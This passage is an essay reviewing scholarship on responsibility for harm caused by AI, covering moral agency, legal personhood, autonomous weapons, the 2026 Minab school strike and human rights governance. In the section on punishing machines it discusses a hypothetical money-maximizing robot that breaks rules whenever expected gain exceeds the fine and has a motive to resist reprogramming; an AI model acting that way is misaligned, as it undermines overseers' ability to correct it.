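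Hew turns this into a general test for moral agency. The test traces a machine's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. A machine with several suppliers has several chains. If every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent and those humans hold all the responsibility. A mousetrap fails the test because its chain reaches a human after one step. A program that learns from experience has a longer chain, because its current rules come from a learning procedure, but it also fails because a human wrote that procedure.

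To escape, a system would have to rewrite the rules that produced it so thoroughly that nobody could trace them back to a person. The chain would then form a loop instead of ending at an outside human. Hew thinks neural networks might one day do this, since some units could set the rules for others. But a network does not qualify if humans determine its states and weights by training it.

He also denies that responsibility shrinks as the chain gets longer. Suppose one machine builds another, which builds another, and the tenth builds a mousetrap. The result is still just a mousetrap, so the extra generations cannot have shifted any blame to it from the people who started the chain. By this reasoning, developers whose AI model helped to train its successor would be no less responsible for the successor.

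Chinen compares this to the argument that physical causes or God determine everything people do, and finds it in a sense unanswerable. But it is weak in how its test treats humans. A person's habits of learning come partly from parents and teachers, so her chain might also seem to end with other people. Hew avoids this by proposing that a sane adult counts as one of the suppliers of her own rules. That may well be true, but it assumes what separates people from machines, and someone who thinks a learning machine also contributes to its own rules could ask why it does not count as a supplier too.

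Lawrence Solum, a law professor, approached the question in 1992 by imagining a program that manages trusts, which are arrangements for looking after money on someone else's behalf. At first the program only helps a human trustee. Later it invests so well that people setting up trusts require the human to follow its advice, and she signs papers for thousands of trusts she barely looks at. Finally, someone leaves her out and names the program as trustee.

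One could object that a human must still be available for difficult decisions and is therefore the real trustee. Solum finds this strange if the program runs thousands of trusts and hardly ever calls for help, because the real trustee would then be an unidentified person who had never had anything to do with the trust. Chinen also thinks it would be somewhat strained to hold the human trustee responsible if, after running thousands of trusts without a mishap, the program made a mistake that would count as malpractice.

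Solum is convincing about who does the work, but this does not refute Hew's point about who deserves blame, because a company can do a trustee's job without having a conscience. If a business owned the program and collected fees from thousands of trusts, it would seem reasonable to make that business, rather than the absent human, pay for the occasional failure.

### Punishing a machine

To hold a machine responsible, people need some way to penalize it when it misbehaves. J. Storrs Hall, who writes on machine ethics, thinks the threat of punishment could deter a machine that calculates the consequences of its actions. In his example, which Chinen recounts in a footnote, a robot cares only about how much money it has. Given a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, it takes the $10. Its owners can get it to take the $5 instead by threatening a $6 fine for taking the $10, which would leave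 it with only $4.

The example depends on the fine being certain. If the robot estimated a 50% chance of being caught, the $6 fine would cost it $3 on average, leaving $7, and it would take the $10 again. The owners would then need a fine of more than $10 to deter it. A robot like this would break any rule if doing so earned it more, after subtracting the expected fine, than obeying.

Hall also imagines threatening to change what the robot wants, so that it would prefer the $5 bill. The robot would rather avoid this because it would end up poorer by its present standards. Chinen takes Hall's point to be that a threat of reprogramming can influence a robot too. But for the same reason, the robot would have a motive to resist correction, which is a drawback in a machine that might need it.

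Asaro replies that deterring the individual robot is only one purpose of punishment. People also punish to give wrongdoers what they deserve, to discourage others and to reform the offender. Other writers suggest confining a program to part of a network, deleting it without a backup or banning its use. Sparrow doubts that any of this would be fully satisfactory, because he thinks punishment requires suffering. This leads Chinen to ask whether it would be ethical to build a machine that could feel something like pain.

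Sparrow's objection applies most strongly to retribution. Deleting a dangerous program protects people whether or not the program suffers, and a fine can compensate a victim even if no one feels bad about paying it. But fining a robot helps a victim only if the robot has money.

### The practical case for legal personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Legislators could give it to a machine without deciding whether the machine is conscious or free. Corporations are legal persons, and ships are too in some respects. Chinen told AI and Faith that the reasons for treating them as persons were almost purely practical, since personhood lets creditors and injured people bring claims.

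The case for machines is similar. Chopra and White would hold some machines themselves liable, partly because they expect claimants to have trouble winning product liability cases. They point out that courts often consider what someone did rather than their state of mind, and they think legal responsibility should not require everything that moral responsibility does. Chinen describes several ways to ensure that victims are paid. The law could require each machine to have a minimum amount of capital, or a register could record the damage each machine causes so that its owner or a common fund pays for it. Solum suggests that a machine could buy insurance against its own mistakes.

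The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that people can be justified in holding a machine accountable even if it is not a moral agent. Personhood could secure compensation for the victim and divide liability more fairly between the machine and the other parties. Chinen infers from this that holding people responsible by association does not deal adequately with harm that people and machines cause together.

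But Chinen also doubts, in a footnote, that personhood solves the problem of who should bear the loss. Unless machines can earn and keep their own income, the money must still come from a person or a company. Suppose a delivery robot has $50,000 of required capital, provided by its owner, and causes $200,000 of damage. Someone must still pay the other $150,000. If personhood also protected the owner from further claims, as it usually protects a corporation's shareholders, the victim would be worse off than if she could sue the owner directly. He is less troubled when the owner is a corporation, because its shareholders profit from the machine and can reasonably accept smaller dividends.

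This objection seems to me decisive against personhood as a source of money, though personhood might still simplify lawsuits. Compulsory insurance would protect victims just as well if the owner bought it.

 

Recent scholars disagree about whether personhood is necessary. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a person. They apply the idea to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider and think it serves the practical purposes of personhood while keeping humans responsible. If they are right, lawyers could stop at this point on Chinen's path without reaching the question of machine rights.

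In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, Rivers (2026) takes the opposite view and defends legal personhood for some existing kinds of AI. Rivers compares autonomous weapons to employees of a military enterprise. Rivers also argues that humanoid sex robots should have legal rights against violence, while presuming that they cannot feel pleasure or pain. The main reason given is that the robots might worsen injustices that already make it hard to enforce the rights of women and girls.

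### From duties to rights and moral concern

Once a machine has legal duties, people may ask whether it should have rights too. Chinen told AI and Faith that letting injured people claim compensation from a machine almost gives the machine a kind of property right, and he called such changes "baby steps" toward personhood. The machine would need assets to pay them, and the law would have to protect those assets from other people.

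The justification for broader rights is less clear. If rights exist only because legislators grant them, legislators could presumably take them away. If rights depend on a quality such as intelligence, anyone who argues this has to show that humans have rights because of that quality, and then explain why everything else that has it should not get rights too. Chinen notes that writers on both sides also compare machines to animals, children and even slaves, and so bring old ideas about status into the debate.

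Chinen expects psychology to matter as well as argument. People tend to treat machines as if they were human, and some designers encourage this by building robots that respond to emotions. He thinks this tendency, together with the practical case for personhood, might eventually persuade people that the most sophisticated machines deserve moral concern. Sparrow sets a very high standard, under which a machine would have full moral status only if people found it hard to choose between saving it and saving a human life.

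Other philosophers ask whether a machine can suffer, as people do about animals. Luciano Floridi goes much further, arguing that anything that exists as a coherent body of information deserves at least minimal concern and that losing information is comparable to suffering. David Gunkel objects that any search for a shared quality will exclude somebody. He thinks the question of moral concern for machines has no final answer but is worth asking repeatedly, because it shows people the assumptions in their own ethics.

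Chinen's argument is less convincing here, because behaving well is different from deserving moral concern. A baby deserves concern even though it can't behave morally, and a machine might behave impeccably without feeling anything. If designers succeed in making machines behave well, people could grow fonder of them, but the good behavior would not be evidence that the machines can suffer. His claim is easier to defend as a prediction about what people will demand than as a reason to agree with them.

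Center on Long-Term Risk's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that programs trained through reward and punishment already have a very small but nonzero ethical importance, because they learn in ways strikingly similar to animal and human brains. The argument does not depend on the programs behaving well or having any legal status. It also raises a moral concern about Hall's proposal, since on this view punishing a machine might matter slightly to the machine.

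In an interview with AI and Faith shortly before his 2023 book came out, Chinen mentioned research into machine equivalents of emotion and pain. He expected this research to lead to arguments that AI systems are like people, but said that treating them as people seemed "very far in the future".

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against giving legal personhood to AI. These laws do not contradict Chinen, who predicted stronger calls for personhood but not that legislatures would agree to them. They are an uncertain measure of opinion about AI because both also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. A later legislature could repeal either law, and neither settles who should pay when a machine injures someone.

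## Weapons, state responsibility and human rights

The third situation in Chinen's 2016 article, after the self-driving car and the shopping program, is a weapon that selects its own targets and fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers. When a machine kills civilians in war, people want compensation, but they also expect someone to stand trial if the attack was a crime. A criminal conviction normally requires a guilty mind.

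### Who could answer for the weapon

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to use no more force than necessary to achieve a military objective. Chinen explains that this law centers on the soldier, the officer in the field and the commanding officer. Suppose an army sends a drone to find and destroy tanks, and the drone fires on a school bus. Putting the drone on trial would be pointless, and the soldier who launched it only meant to hit tanks.

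Under the rule of command responsibility, military superiors can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Several writers whom Chinen cites doubt that this rule would work for autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the officer in the field would have the required state of mind, let alone a commander further away. The rule also applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and if a drone cannot have a guilty mind, there may be no crime for the commander to prevent.

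Chinen notes that an officer who instructs a machine to commit a war crime is obviously liable for it. It would also be hard to excuse a commander who kept using the drone after it had hit two buses. Responsibility is harder to assign for the first accident involving a weapon that everyone had good reason to trust. But a human pilot who honestly mistook a bus for a tank might not be guilty of a war crime either, so part of this gap in responsibility existed before autonomous weapons.

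The state is the remaining candidate for responsibility. Chinen cites Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer, for the argument that a weapon's actions count as the state's own because the state deployed it as part of its official functions. Nobody would have to prove what any particular officer was thinking. Chinen compares this to strict liability for self-driving cars. Holding the state responsible could provide compensation, but nobody would go to prison.

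### Whether armies should use such weapons

Sparrow thinks a machine's autonomy weakens the case for blaming anyone else, and concludes that it would be unethical to use weapons if nobody would be responsible for what they did. Chinen replies, as he does for other machines, that using them could still be legal. He worries that armies would then have little incentive to design and use weapons to comply with the law of war.

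Chinen is right that a lack of accountability does not make a weapon unlawful, but the unpredictability that causes it might. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the law of war already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. An attacker who cannot anticipate what a system will do cannot limit its effects. On this reading, the unpredictable machines that most worry Sparrow are also the hardest to use lawfully.

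Christopher Toscano, who favors developing autonomous weapons, thinks existing law is sufficient for now because humans will stay involved in decisions to use them. He expects the machines to comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, since they can stay objective and act more cautiously. They also record data constantly, which could help investigators establish what a commander knew.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman think arguments like Sparrow's appeal mainly to people who trust criminal trials of individuals to enforce the law of war. They would encourage compliance in other ways, and they worry that the threat of prosecution would deter people from developing weapons that could spare civilians. This worry is reasonable if the weapons do reduce civilian deaths, but an army that cannot be held to account has less reason to find out whether they do.

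### The school strike in Minab

A strike during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility even when people make the decisions. According to Human Rights Watch, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose the munitions. Anthropic's Claude model was part of the system.

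Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame that strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

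Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

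Maven recommends targets but does not attack them by itself, so Minab is closer to the case Toscano finds manageable, in which humans are still involved, than to the one Chinen had in mind. Yet months later nobody had publicly accepted responsibility. The recorded data Toscano points to also helps only if the military lets outsiders see it.

The speed of the campaign also matters, since a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, although many people can work on different targets at once. Human Rights Watch argues that people tend to defer to a machine's recommendations, and that an army must take all feasible precautions to verify a target. An army that chooses a method that leaves too little time for this cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. This reasoning would shift attention from the person who approved a particular strike to the commanders who set the pace,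 whose decisions are easier to identify.

The strike is still weak evidence that AI creates a responsibility gap, since outdated intelligence also causes mistakes when no AI is involved. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps. The United States later paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured, but nobody stood trial.

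### Whether citizens should pay for their state

Chinen (2014), in *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility*, asks whether there is any justification for making citizens pay for their state's wrongful acts. American taxpayers, for example, paid for the Belgrade bombing although they had not chosen the target. The article is about states in general and does not discuss machines, but it raises the same problem as his later work on how a company's responsibility passes to its members.

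The horizontal dimension in the title is what a state owes other states, and the vertical dimension is what it owes its own citizens, including respect for their human rights. The two can conflict because a government that pays compensation must either raise taxes or spend less on something else. If it cuts health care or education, it may violate its citizens' rights to make up for a wrong they did not commit.

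Chinen's main example is Paraguay. In 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Paraguay had failed to provide the Xákmok Kásek indigenous community with adequate water, food, health care and education. It also held the state responsible for the deaths of 13 people who had gone without medical care. Two years later, in a separate case, an arbitration tribunal ordered Paraguay to pay an investor $39 million plus interest under a treaty with Switzerland. Paraguay did not argue that either obligation should reduce the other, and Chinen accepts that a government would not spend every dollar it saved on human rights. The example shows how the two obligations could conflict, but it does not show that this award made anyone worse off.

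The main statement of the law on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, treats the state as a single unit and gives little attention to the people inside it. The commission considered a limit on payments that would deprive a population of its means of subsistence. It rejected the idea because it had no precedent and states might abuse it.

To explain why the problem is so persistent, Chinen uses complexity theory, a group of ideas about how large numbers of simple interactions produce patterns that nobody planned. Birds, for example, can form a V simply by keeping up with each other and avoiding collisions. Chinen suggests that a state emerges in a similar way from the interactions of individuals, families and groups, together with tools such as language and law. The state persists, adapts and affects the people who make it up.

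If this is right, a state is more than a legal fiction and more than the sum of its citizens. Chinen concludes that it makes sense to hold the state itself responsible, because it has effects of its own. But he also concludes that a citizen's actions are usually not directly linked to the state's, so any rule that makes citizens pay will be partly arbitrary. He cites David Bella's example of scientists at a government organization who together produced biological weapons by following fairly ordinary rules and incentives.

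Other justifications for making citizens pay also have problems. One justification is that citizens benefit from their state, but most were born into it and cannot easily leave. Another is that voters in a democracy authorized what their government did. Chinen points out that this might excuse a dictatorship from paying, because its people never consented, while a democracy would have to pay in full.

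Chinen therefore proposes what he calls second-best remedies. Before ordering a payment, a tribunal should consider how the payment would affect human rights in the responsible state. That state could also direct its remaining money to the people who need public services most.

Complexity theory seems to support Chinen's argument less than he suggests. He admits that it may describe real societies only by analogy, and making innocent taxpayers pay would be troubling whether or not states behave like complex systems. But if the responsible state does not pay, the loss stays with the victims, who had even less to do with the wrong. Chinen recognizes that fairness seems to favor the victims. The burden on taxpayers is a good reason to limit ruinous payments, but not to excuse ordinary ones.

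When a state pays compensation for harm caused by autonomous weapons, the burden on its citizens may often be small. The $32.5 million that the United States paid after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a tiny share of its budget and did not require cuts to public services. But such small payments also give a government little financial reason to be more careful.

### Human rights as a standard for AI

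Chinen's more recent work is about rules that could prevent harm. *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Chinen, 2023) argues that a transnational law of AI is starting to emerge through formal and informal standards, as companies, professional associations, states, international organizations and other groups interact. It also argues that people should ultimately judge this law by international human rights.

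In an October 2024 podcast, *Mark Chinen on International Human Rights Law* (Frazier, Chinen and Patja, 2024), Chinen compared AI governance to a fractal, a shape that looks similar at every scale. For instance, large technology companies take part at every level, from the individual firm to the United Nations, and many of the same tools appear throughout.

Human rights treaties bind states, so a treaty usually affects a company only after a state passes a law to apply it. *AI, business, and international human rights* (Chinen, 2024) explains how the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are meant to fill this gap. Under these principles, states must protect human rights, companies should respect them, and victims should have a remedy. Companies should also carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually working to find, prevent and account for the harm they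 do to human rights.

This includes harm linked to a company's business partners. An AI developer might have to check whether a contractor employs children to label its training data, or whether a police force is misusing its facial recognition software. The company would answer for others' conduct, but could protect itself by checking properly. Due diligence therefore avoids much of the unfairness that Chinen sees in responsibility by association, because a company is at fault for its own failure to check.

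The Guiding Principles are not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether companies follow them. Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft all say the principles inform their human rights policies. Chinen describes how European lawmakers then began to make parts of the principles compulsory. France and Norway require larger companies to carry out due diligence on human rights in general, while Germany's law focuses on labor and the environment. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. These users include public bodies and companies that evaluate creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

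The most ambitious measure was an EU directive on corporate due diligence, which was still in draft when Chinen wrote. It would require large companies in every industry to investigate their supply chains. Companies that failed to do so could face penalties and lawsuits by victims. In an extreme case, a company might have to stop working with a partner.

### Vague, Western and weakly enforced

Chinen told Frazier and colleagues that he sees human rights mainly as a source of goals from which regulators can derive more specific rules, though some rights are already enforceable. For example, a right to privacy doesn't specify how an engineer should train a model, but regulators can use it to justify a rule about which data the engineer may use. This is a good answer to critics who say human rights are too vague to regulate something as technical as AI, as long as someone writes the specific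 rules.

Another objection is that human rights are Western values that powerful countries impose on everyone else. Chinen replies that almost every country has accepted the main human rights documents, which at least gives them a common language for disagreement. Frazier suggested that people in Zimbabwe might be more willing than Westerners to share health data with their government if this helped doctors detect tuberculosis. Chinen would let societies differ on such choices, but he thinks some acts violate human rights in any culture. He notes that even China has used the language of human rights to defend its treatment of people in Xinjiang. This supports his claim about a common language, but it also shows that a government can use the language without changing what it does.

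Chinen largely concedes that enforcement is weak. He also agrees with Frazier that technology companies might favor international rules because they expect those rules to have less force than national laws. His main reply is that Europe was turning the principles into binding law, so his case depends heavily on whether Europe continues to do so.

Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, sees similar advantages in human rights law, such as authoritative definitions of disputed terms like fairness. But Su warns that companies can mistake meeting a set of indicators for respecting rights, and so end up regulating themselves. Chinen's replies do not fully address this problem. Compulsory due diligence could make it worse if regulators only check whether a company has filed a report, so it matters whether victims can sue.

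### Whether the rules are becoming stricter

Chinen wrote that human rights norms for business were turning from principles into law, but that this was meeting resistance. The EU's adoption of the due diligence directive in 2024 supported his view. In the podcast that October, he called the right of victims to sue one of the directive's major developments. But lawmakers postponed the directive in April 2025, and that December the European Parliament approved a deal to narrow it.

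| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | Deal of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Lawsuits by victims | EU-wide rule on liability | Left to national law |
| Companies must start to comply | From July 2027 | July 2029 |

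The largest technology companies would still be legally required to carry out due diligence. But losing the common liability rule is a serious setback for Chinen's argument, because a victim's chance of compensation will depend on which country's law applies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. During the negotiations, the United States reportedly wanted to exclude private companies, while the EU wanted to include them. Chinen saw a dilemma, since a strict treaty might lose the United States, home to most of the major AI companies, and a weaker one might achieve little. The negotiators compromised by letting each state either apply the convention's obligations to companies or address the risks companies pose in some other way.

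The United States and the EU signed the convention in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The convention supports Chinen's view to some extent, because it is a binding treaty rather than another set of principles. But a state can join without accepting the same duties for its companies as for its public authorities.

Neither the convention nor the AI Act covers national defense, so both leave out the weapons that raise Chinen's problem most seriously. States have discussed these weapons separately in Geneva, under a UN treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Halfway through a conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference worked by consensus, and Russia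 refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the agreement allows two years to suggest rules that could be optional. The talks among 128 countries will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

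This goes against the idea that norms are hardening, at least for weapons, but it fits a prediction in a footnote to Chinen's 2016 article. He wrote that legal limits on how sophisticated autonomous machines become were unlikely in the near term, because people see advantages in the machines and the threats are diffuse. The states that want binding rules could write their own treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, though Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty.
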